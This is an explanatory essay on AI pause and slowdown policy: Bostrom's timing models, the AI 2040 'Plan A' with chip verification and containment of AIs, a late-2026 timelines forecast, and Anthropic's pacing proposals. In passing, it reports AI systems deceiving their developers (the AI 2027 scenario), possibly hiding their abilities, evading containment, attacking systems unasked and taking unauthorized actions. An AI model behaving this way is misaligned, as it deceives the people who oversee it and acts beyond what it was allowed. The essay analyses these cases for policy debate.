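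(The published table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. A forum reader found the slip by rerunning the model.)

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work moves at a moderate pace. If the work goes fast, researchers soon finish most of it, so a long wait adds little. If it goes very slowly, people die during the wait and the launch becomes hardly any safer.

In this model, launching can be very dangerous even after the best possible delay. The risk at which people should stop waiting depends on mortality and the pace of safety work, but not on the initial risk. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, they should launch once it has fallen to 19%. If it cuts the risk by 50% a year, they should wait until it falls to about 3%.

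The assumed mortality of 2.5% also makes short waits look more harmful than they are. A constant death rate of 2.5% gives people an average of 40 more years of life, but most people now alive will die decades from now. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million of the world's 8.3 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If the simplified rule uses that rate, waiting at 20% risk is worthwhile as long as the risk falls by at least 0.6 percentage points a year, rather than two. In the full formula, the best delay at 20% risk and 10% yearly progress grows from eight months to about eleven years. The true best delay would be slightly shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

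### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom then discounts each future year by 3%, assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, and allows for people's dislike of gambling with their lives. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Each row below adds one of these assumptions to those above it, and every row assumes that safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year.

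| Assumption | 20% risk at the start | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years count less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life becomes twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People dislike the gamble | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting favors waiting here because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries, while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly its full weight. It can also favor haste if life after the launch would be so much better that postponing it is a large loss. But at this pace of safety work and with the 3% discount, an immediate launch is never the best choice under the formula when the risk is above 34%, however good life would become. Above that level, waiting a year improves the odds of reaching the new era by more than the delay takes away.

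### Why the best time to pause comes late

The pace of safety work may change once AGI exists. Bostrom distinguishes the time until AGI is technically ready from any deliberate pause between that point and full deployment. In the first phase, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the AGI system, they can run it under restrictions, look for ways it fails and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects this to produce a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns as they solve the easier problems.

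He divides the pause into four stages. The last column shows what his numbers mean for a system that starts with a 20% risk.

| Stage of the pause | Length | Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 months | 70% | 14% |
| Second | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Third | 5 years | 5% | 8% |
| Fourth | Unlimited | 2% | Falls very slowly |

If such a system were ready today, his model would recommend a pause of 1.3 years, which covers the first two stages. The simplified rule, under which a pause should continue only while it lowers the risk by at least about two points a year, gives the same answer. The second stage lowers the risk by about 3.5 points in a year, but the third lowers it by only half a point a year.

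If AGI is instead ten years away and safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year until then, the risk will already have fallen from 20% to 12%, and the best pause is only 3.6 months. But if people could also speed up the first phase, the best plan in the model would be to build the system at once and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then taking time before deploying it.

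The stages are guesses, and the windfall might be smaller than assumed. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström shares Yudkowsky's worry that a dangerous system might hide its abilities or goals, which could give researchers studying it false confidence. But some faults appear only in the finished system, which is why engineers test aircraft before carrying passengers.

The case for a late pause also depends less on the assumed death rate than the case for hurrying does. Suppose safety work before the system exists would cut the risk by 10% a year. One more year would then take about one percentage point off the 10.5% risk at launch. At 2.5% annual mortality, a year's wait has to cut the risk by more than two points to be worthwhile, so it is better to hurry. At the actual death rate of 0.75%, a cut of 0.7 points is enough, so it is better to go slower. A late pause is worthwhile at either rate.

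Hurrying is also risky because the pause may not happen. If developers skip the ten years of preparation and then cannot pause because of competition, they launch at 20% risk instead of 12%. By Bostrom's measure, skipping the preparation would still be the better choice, because at his mortality rate 22% of people now alive would die during those ten years. For anyone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, it would be much worse.

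### Letting tests decide

A fixed date makes less sense if researchers can learn how dangerous the system is. Bostrom models a case in which nobody knows whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

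In one scenario the tests bring the average launch forward by two years, and in another they push it back by nearly two. The overall benefit is small, at most 3.6% in Bostrom's measure of value, because he assumes few, crude tests. A system with a 20% risk would pass three tests in a row about half of the time, and one with a 10% risk would pass them 73% of the time, so three passes do little to distinguish the two. A system with an 80% risk would almost certainly fail at least one. The tests are also useless unless the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

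### Priority for the worst off

The best launch date differs from person to person. Under the simplified rule, when the risk from launching is 20%, an 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying each year should accept a wait only if that risk falls by more than eight points a year. For a healthy 20-year-old, almost any yearly drop in risk is enough to justify waiting. People whose lives are poor or painful also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch.

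Many ethical theories give extra weight to helping those who are worst off, and Bostrom argues that this favors an earlier date, though he gives no table for it. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average.

One view of fairness favors more caution instead. If a full life lasts about seventy years and anything beyond that adds little, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch and the old have little to gain from a successful one. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that people may undervalue extra years only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. Even under those conditions, he notes, more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 in one study would have given up at most a month of their remaining year for excellent health.

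### How a pause could backfire

These models treat the launch date as something a person could set with a dial. In practice, somebody has to bring about a pause, and Bostrom lists ways that this could go wrong:

- The pause comes too early, people decide it was pointless, and they refuse a later one that would have helped.
- Badly written rules add paperwork and slow useful products without reducing the real danger.
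- Developers carry on in secret or in less cooperative countries.
- Governments exempt national security, so the work moves to the military, where there is less oversight and more risk of a coup.
- Nobody heeds the calls for a pause, no disaster follows, and people stop listening to those who warned of one.
- The campaign persuades governments that AI is strategically vital, and they compete harder.
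- Countries agree to pause, then cheat or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.
- The economy slumps, and people come to see life as a fight over limited resources.
- The world spends longer exposed to existing AI and to other dangers that better AI could have reduced.
- The authority that enforces the pause pushes the world toward totalitarianism.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so an overhang makes the eventual jump more dangerous.
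- Some campaigners become violent, or opinion grows too polarized for careful policy.
- AI companies close ranks and push safety researchers aside.
- A temporary pause turns into a permanent ban.

Bostrom gives no probabilities, and no single pause could suffer from all of these problems at once. For example, a pause loose enough for developers to evade is unlikely to become a permanent worldwide ban. One forum reader replied that the world controls nuclear material without living under a global dictatorship.

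The danger of longer exposure depends on what researchers achieve during the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that stops increasing its AI's capability but keeps the AI it has. If that AI poses a constant risk *w* each month, a pause of *n* months with no useful safety research adds *n* × *w* to the total risk. At 0.1% a month, a year's pause adds 1.2 percentage points. If researchers learn enough to cut the monthly risk by about 10% each month, the year adds 0.7 points, and what they have learned also makes the later stages safer.

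A pause could become permanent even if nobody intended it. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water each time. Those people might also keep waiting because they are neither old nor sick, and their successors might do the same. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, adds a financial reason. A pause would interrupt the huge flow of investment that AI progress now depends on, and that flow might be hard to restart. This could cause a long slowdown, but it is weak evidence that nobody would ever build superintelligence, since chips would keep getting cheaper.

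Bostrom's model would not delay the launch forever if safety work goes as expected. A forum reader suspected that it would, because the recommended delay would be another three years every time anyone consulted the model. But if the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the recommended delay is 9.4 years at first and 8.4 years a year later, when the risk is 45%.

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over its rivals. This needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thought any lead was only a few months, which would cover the first stage of his pause but not the productive year after it. A government moratorium could last longer but brings more of the listed dangers, particularly if it exempts the military. A worldwide ban could close that loophole, but it would need strict enforcement and might never end. He sees some promise in a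 limited deal in which the United States and China both suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that the machines are idle.

### Future generations

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent. He objects most to the paper leaving out future generations, whose importance Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish. He also accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey" defense, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when criticized. Here the bold claim would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying follows from certain assumptions.

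Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a similar complaint in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality. He also pointed out that the paper often states its conclusions without repeating the condition that only existing people count. This is a fair criticism of the surgery analogy, because a failed operation kills only the patient, who chose to have it.

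Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a more complicated ethics and so is worth working out. He had followed the opposite view in earlier papers. He also thinks governments act more as if they cared about living citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

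Even a little concern for future people greatly changes the results. One reader reran the simplest timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% each year, they would wait eleven years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

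The simplified rule shows why. Suppose that humanity's survival is worth *k* times as much as everything people now alive stand to gain. Waiting then pays as long as the yearly fall in risk is greater than

*m* × (1 − *p*) / (1 + *k*)

At 2.5% mortality and 20% risk, the required fall in risk is two percentage points a year if *k* is 0, one point if it is 1 and 0.2 points if it is 9. The advice to hurry therefore depends less on the medical forecasts than on a moral premise that Bostrom doesn't fully accept.

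### People's own wishes

Jan Kulveit, lead author of the paper on gradual disempowerment, objected in the same discussion that ordinary people want more than long and pleasant lives. They want their children to do well, they don't want the world to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favors a later launch, but concern for aging parents favors an earlier one. He also thought AI could explain the world better than anyone does now. He left the wish for humanity to survive, which is probably the most important of the three, to a possible later paper.

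Häggström asks who would have the right to take the risk. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom, replying to Kulveit, compared the choice to surgery, where the patient makes the final decision, and said that an analysis can inform the choice without settling who should make it. He added that the actual decision will probably not come from a fully legitimate process. That prediction is realistic, but it supports Häggström's worry that a few people will make the choice for everyone else.

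### If people live longer anyway

The case for haste weakens if medicine can extend lives without superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's examples, people learn that the rate of age-related decline will soon drop by 90%. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI at the same risk of death that they now run in less than ten. In a more extreme case in his tables, mortality falls to 1/1,400 a year as soon as AGI is ready. If the system is ready today and the AI risk starts at 80%, the best pause grows from 6 years to 18, or to 34 with a discount rate of 1.5%. If mortality doubles instead, for example because near-AGI systems help people make weapons, the best pause shrinks to less than three years.

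One forum reader complained that Bostrom works out what a medical breakthrough would change but never estimates how likely one is. Others suggested cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify a longer wait. But longevity research has moved slowly, and hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed up medical progress, which he took as another reason to pause as late as possible.

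### A few years or a few centuries

Many people who want to slow down as AGI approaches would oppose a delay of centuries, and the numbers support treating short and long delays differently. At present death rates, about 4% of people now alive would die during a five-year delay. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, it would fall to 12% over those five years. A century of work could bring it close to zero, but almost nobody now alive would live to benefit.

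Counting only future generations doesn't justify waiting forever either, because something other than AI could destroy humanity first. Suppose the chance of this is 0.1% a year. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, waiting stops being worthwhile after about 29 years, when that risk is just under 1%. If safety work cuts the risk by only 1% a year, waiting remains worthwhile for about 79 years.

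## The plan to delay superintelligence to 2040

The most detailed plan for delaying superintelligence by about ten years grew out of a forecast of what would happen without a delay. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined an American company whose AI systems take over its research during 2027. Its staff then find signs that the best system has been deceiving them. A small committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it, with a Chinese rival only months behind.

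In the race ending, the committee keeps the system running. The system designs a successor that serves the original system's goals and eventually wipes out humanity. In the slowdown ending, the committee shuts the system down and goes back to a more transparent design. People survive, but a few of them control the most powerful AI in the world. The story was a forecast, not a recommendation of either ending.

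In July 2026 Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, which describes what the group thinks should happen instead. It is another year-by-year story, because the group believes that most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. The group assumes wise decisions by the US government but tries to portray everyone else realistically. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal.

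### What would happen in each stage

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, sets out the stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal, declare where their AI chips are and pause new training runs |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models in inspected data centers, up to a ceiling that both countries raise together |
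| Mid-2030s | Progress stops at about the level of the most brilliant people, and huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment and other problems |
| About 2040 | Once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, they give them the last word over nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, companies would also have to publish their research, including their algorithms, and give others access to their models. They would keep the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private, because anyone holding them could remove the safeguards or use the model to start a secret project. Sharing everything else is meant to stop a company from hiding a dangerous discovery and to let dozens of others catch up, so that no single company or country ends up in charge.

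The extra years are mainly for alignment research. The mid-2030s AIs might not be trustworthy, so the plan relies on containing them. Their data centers would have connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards would search visitors for storage devices, and AIs from rival companies would watch for suspicious behavior and report it to people.

In Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says he thinks this stage would fail because people working with AIs on alignment would settle on wrong answers. Containment can stop an AI from escaping, but it can't show whether the AI's research is correct. Plan A's main stated worry is also a harmful design that passes every safeguard. Soares still calls the plan the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, and he thinks trying it might produce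 evidence that convinces governments to stop altogether.

Plan A delays superintelligence much more than it delays automation. In the podcast summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The government pays everyone a dividend, which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for steeply falling prices. People would be very rich, but they would lose the bargaining power of their labor within about six years of the deal. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why institutions serve people, the plan would bring on gradual disempowerment while guarding against a sudden takeover. The plan relies on AI advisers to help voters and politicians govern better, but this would help only if governments still had to listen to voters.

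### Why not stop completely?

The authors compare Plan A with four alternatives. Plan B is to sabotage Chinese AI projects to gain time. Under Plan C, the leading developer would use its lead to work on safety, and under Plan D everyone would race. Plan S is to shut down frontier development.

They are sympathetic to Plan S but expect it to collapse within about a decade. Alexander's precedents are the START treaties, which limited American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear weapons for about three decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. A deal with a constant 3% chance of failing each year has a 72% chance of lasting the eleven years from 2029 to 2040. At 10% a year, the chance falls to 31%.

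This is a good argument for using the time well, but it applies to Plan A too. The authors accept that the choice depends on how stable the deal is and on whether more capable AI would help with safety early on. Their preferred version of Plan S would freeze capability for several years while the world worked out how to proceed, which is similar to the pause at the start of Plan A.

### How inspectors would check

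Both governments would first need to know where the chips are. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. To find existing chips, they would check sales records and look for buildings that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. By the plan's estimate, this would find 98.5% of them. The two countries would then move the chips to data centers that both could inspect.

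Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record the traffic on a data center's network cables. The operator commits in advance to a log of its work, so it can't rewrite the log later. Inspectors pick entries at random and repeat the computation on isolated machines. If the results don't match, the chips were doing something other than the logged work.

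Random checks are good at catching sustained cheating. If 1% of the entries are false, the chance that 500 checks all miss them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. This works only if the devices capture all the traffic and somebody has declared the data center. Even then, a matching log confirms only what ran and can't establish that a model is safe. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes safety testing and a system's capabilities and tendencies among the things one party might need to prove to another.

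The equipment for verifying a pause isn't ready. In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described the engineers working on it as a small group. Alexander thought in July that it would take one or two years. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David, in Somerville, 2026) concludes that governments wanting to pause training now would probably have to switch data centers off and check compliance with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would make a treaty much cheaper by letting the data centers reopen, but a pause could start without these tools.

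### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Plan A assumes that China or the United States might hide the remaining 1.5% of chips. It calculates that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason it recommends against a much longer delay. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

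The estimate depends heavily on algorithms, because better algorithms let the same chips do more. The table shows how long the hidden 1.5% would take to match what all the world's AI chips could do when the deal began.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 10.4 years |
| 2 times | 6.1 years |
| 3 times | 3.8 years |

The bottom row uses Genewein and colleagues' estimate of the recent rate. Matching the world's original capacity would not by itself produce superintelligence, and hidden chips would wear out with no new ones to replace them. But a secret project could read all the research that Plan A requires others to publish, without publishing its own.

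Publication should also slow the research down, since a company has less reason to pay for a better algorithm if its rivals get it free. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the slowdown as partly intended, but raises the concern that safety research would slow down too. Preventing that would require separate funding.

### What happens if the deal breaks down

Plan A lets companies keep building data centers throughout the 2030s, which would recreate the overhang problem on a much larger scale. Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that this would make a breakdown of the deal more dangerous. Companies would have far more computing power than today, along with published algorithms that the deal had banned as too dangerous. A country that left the deal could use both, and the number of companies and countries able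 to do so would grow every year.

Davidson points out that whether the plan is worth trying depends on how high the risk would be without it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% without the plan, 2% if the deal holds and 60% if it breaks down. The plan then reduces the risk only if the chance of a breakdown is below about 14%. Over eleven years, that allows a failure rate of at most 1.4% a year, which is lower than that of the START treaties. If the risk is instead 90% without a deal and 99% after a breakdown, the plan is worth trying even with a 90% chance of failure. The plan reflects a view much closer to the second case.

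The plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction." China would put its new data centers in Canada, and the United States would put its own in Mongolia. If the deal failed, each side would move to seize the other's chips, but the owner would destroy them first, so neither side could use its chips to race ahead.

Kyle Corbitt, a critic Mowshowitz quotes, can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centers, especially if their country was chosen because the United States could easily invade it. Mowshowitz thinks enough money would solve that. A harder problem is that by 2035 the data centers would do most of the economy's work and pay for everyone's dividend, so a president who ordered their destruction would cut off the country's income. This should discourage both sides from breaking the deal, but it also gives a leader a strong reason to hesitate before giving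 that order, and a rival might count on that.

Plan A's lead author, Thomas Larsen, accepts that building more data centers makes sense only if faster progress has large benefits and both verification and compute destruction are reliable. If either safeguard looks doubtful, the obvious change is to build far fewer data centers. People would then get smaller dividends and slower medical progress, but a breakdown would be less dangerous.

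### Who would agree, and who would decide

The authors think China would accept a deal because it is behind and would rather tie than lose the race. It also has the same worries about disruption and loss of control. But the United States would have to give up its lead, and the American companies that hold that lead would lose the most, so the authors expect them to oppose a deal strongly. The authors get around this by assuming a wise American government, although Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they know they face a gridlocked Congress and deep distrust between the two countries. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen.

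That is a fair reason to publish a plan, but it makes the plan hard to judge. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on the drafts, complains that readers can't easily tell its goals from its predictions. Larsen answers with a supplement that separates the two. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) wants people to work for a global pause but prepare for not getting one. In that case, companies that take the danger seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead lasted and use the time for alignment research.

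Another gap is how the partners would make decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for describing inspections and mutual threats in detail but including no decision procedures. A body that Davidson calls the Consortium would decide which algorithms were too dangerous to use. When one country objects to another's research, Plan A's proposal is that "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it."

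The Consortium would control what the world's most important industry could build, and inspectors would watch both the data centers and the special economic zones where growth was fastest. In Alexander's account, countries other than the United States and China would join as observers without a real vote. The two governments could then agree to raise the ceiling too quickly, or to keep the best systems for themselves, and nobody could overrule them. Publishing the research would make this easier to notice, but an institution with so much power would also need courts, voting rules and a way for people to appeal.

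In the plan's last stage, in 2040, people would let aligned AIs block coups and control nuclear weapons, while presidents and party leaders kept making ordinary policy. Ngo would prefer a slower handover, and according to Mowshowitz, so would the plan's authors. Even this limited handover could be hard to undo, because the AIs might be unable to distinguish a government trying to take back its weapons from a coup.

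The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the plan's premise implausible because he doesn't believe that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. Mowshowitz replies that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off should oppose the plan. Whether the plan's drawbacks are reasonable therefore depends a great deal on how soon superintelligence could arrive. Accelerationists object to any slowdown, but Kokotajlo told Semafor that people must avoid the risks if they want the growth.

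### The November 2026 forecast

In November, four months after proposing a deal for 2029, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the critical stage would probably come in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. At that stage, AI would be so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

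This was a sudden change. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their original story, a figure they later raised to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had shortened only slightly. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave a 50% chance that such a researcher would arrive before 2029.

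The main new evidence was METR's investigation of Anthropic, described in the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). METR spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined set of tests had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. That is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

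METR then guessed that AI was now responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Lifland and colleagues used this to estimate how much AI had accelerated progress:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up overall progress 1.7-fold only five months later. A speedup of that size usually requires a larger gain in each researcher's productivity, because researchers also have to wait for computing power.

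Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of turning this into a date.

| Method | Expected arrival of the superhuman researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that AI researchers report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in automated research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speedup gained with each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
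| Run the group's full model, keeping only results that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

Most of these methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Several leave out the further acceleration that automation would bring, which could make their predicted dates too late. The dates could also be too early, because researchers may exaggerate how much AI helps them, and test scores may rise faster than the ability to do open-ended research. METR removed from its public report the evidence that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change.

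Before the investigation, the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup as large as 1.7 by November. For someone who fully trusted that model, METR's findings would make the speedup more likely than not only if they were at least 24 times as probable with the speedup as without it. Findings with a range that extends down to 1.1 are probably not such strong evidence. But the model had never been tested under these conditions, so it is reasonable to trust it less when measurements disagree with it. The new forecast deserves to be taken seriously, but its date is not established.

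If the forecast is right, Plan A's schedule no longer works. Plan A projects only two months between AI that beats top experts and superintelligence, so both could exist before a deal in 2029. Lifland and colleagues once treated a short freeze as the first step in a long program, but they now consider it urgent and therefore want an industry-wide pause before an international agreement. They fear that companies don't know how to align an automated researcher, and that China could steal the method for training one. Companies would have to stop before governments had negotiated anything and before most of the inspection equipment existed.

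### A delay or a standing prohibition

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a ban with no fixed end date on AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. In *Engineering the future*, part of the same work, he argues that people can get almost everything they want from "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of these properties or has them only to a limited degree, such as a program that plays Go brilliantly and does nothing else, or a system that answers questions but takes no action.

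Aguirre wants guarantees for any tool that acts on its own. A developer would have to estimate the probability of a failure and justify the estimate, as engineers do for other dangerous machines. He hopes for mathematical proof of some properties, such as that a person can switch the system off. Researchers can already prove such properties for short programs, and he expects AI to help them with longer ones.

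The two proposals need many of the same institutions. Both depend on knowing where advanced chips are and what large data centers are used for. Both would keep the weights of the most powerful models from public release and would be hard to sustain without China. They differ in what they permit and for how long.

| | Plan A | Aguirre's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | A ceiling that rises until superintelligence | A fixed ban on combining high autonomy, generality and capability |
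| AI as capable as the best human experts in every field | Allowed in guarded data centers | Forbidden if it also acts autonomously |
| Computing power | Grows quickly under inspection | Capped |
| End | About 2040, if alignment succeeds | When somebody can guarantee safety |
| Work | Nearly all automated by the mid-2030s | Large losses over some years, but far fewer jobs replaced entirely |

Aguirre's version would keep more people in the work that gives them influence, and would leave less unused computing power to exploit if the agreement failed. But a fixed cap on chips becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a cap of 100,000 chips would have to fall to about two after ten years to remain equally strict. At 1.5 times a year, it would have to fall to about 1,700. Algorithmic progress would probably slow without large experiments,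 but a prohibition meant to last for decades would eventually have to restrict research as well as machines. Plan A avoids some of this by aiming to finish before small computers become dangerous.

Aguirre argues that waiting has an enormous advantage over rushing, because almost everyone can still enjoy the benefits later. That is true if the delay lasts a few years, but at present death rates about a fifth of the people now alive would die within thirty years. Aguirre admits that slower medical progress would do real harm. His prohibition also has no schedule for ending, so it could become permanent in the way Bostrom fears.

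The line is harder to draw than it was in early 2025. Aguirre thought tools were probably manageable if they stayed about as powerful as the best systems of that time. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were finishing about a third of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A strict version of Aguirre's rule might now require companies to withdraw products that customers depend on, which is much harder than forbidding products that don't exist.

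If the November forecast is right, both proposals would begin by stopping the training of more capable systems and counting the chips. Once inspectors could let the data centers reopen, the AI Futures Project would start building toward AI as capable as the best human experts, which Aguirre would still not allow.

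## Anthropic's attempt to slow the frontier, September to December 2026

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic slowed parts of its own work and asked governments to make its rivals slow down too. This was a smaller step than an industry-wide stop, which needs every leading developer to join. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) called for "pacing", or deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. His reasons were that AI was doing more and more of the research that produces better AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

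Anthropic had reached this position within a few months. In June, it called for the world to have the option of slowing AI development (*AISN #75*), but it doubted that one laboratory could achieve much alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on Amodei's essay, quotes the company as saying that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that was missing.

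In mid-August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough to continue at full speed. Days later, OpenAI paused some model work because its next model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By September 1, Anthropic had also paused some training, after its model Claude took unauthorized actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning.

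### Why 2026 and not 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute wrote a letter asking all leading laboratories to stop developing more powerful models for six months. Elon Musk, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and tens of thousands of others signed it. Gizmodo recounts that no firm policy followed and that Musk launched a competing AI company a few months later.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had no good use for the time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can observe these faults and test remedies. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly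 reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment. His position is close to Bostrom's argument for pausing late.

Researchers can certainly learn more from current models than from those available in 2023, but Amodei understates what people could have done then. The alignment researchers Alexander consulted that year already had enough work to do with existing models. Other useful work didn't depend on how capable the models were. Engineers could have started on inspection equipment, governments could have trained evaluators, and legislatures could have written the laws that Amodei now wants passed quickly.

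His September plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside experts the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, partly because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law.
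3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Without evaluators, nobody outside a company can tell whether it has slowed down as promised, although evaluators don't slow anything down themselves.

### Five principles for a law

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined what a federal law on frontier AI should contain. Amodei again rejected a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely.

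| Principle | What the law would do | Direct effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess alignment, monitoring and security risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | None |
| Testing and auditing | Require tests by a government agency or an organization it licenses | Only if a model fails |
| Embedded evaluators | Require every frontier company to admit them | None |
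| Speed limit | Bar companies from using a much more capable model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days | Slows AI research that relies on AI |
| Pacing the frontier | Cap the computing power used for AI research, or block training and deployment when safety hasn't kept up | Slows or stops new models |

The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei points out that recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. Companies have for years used AI to write code that filters training data, without raising much concern. At the other extreme, a model could design its successor, and that successor the next, with no person involved or able to understand the result. A waiting period is meant to keep companies from reaching that extreme while still allowing ordinary uses. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

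On the fifth principle, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei is open to both capping computing power and blocking models that lack matching safeguards, but is more enthusiastic about blocking. Blocking gives a company that wants to train its next model sooner a reason to improve its safeguards sooner, which a cap on computing power does not.

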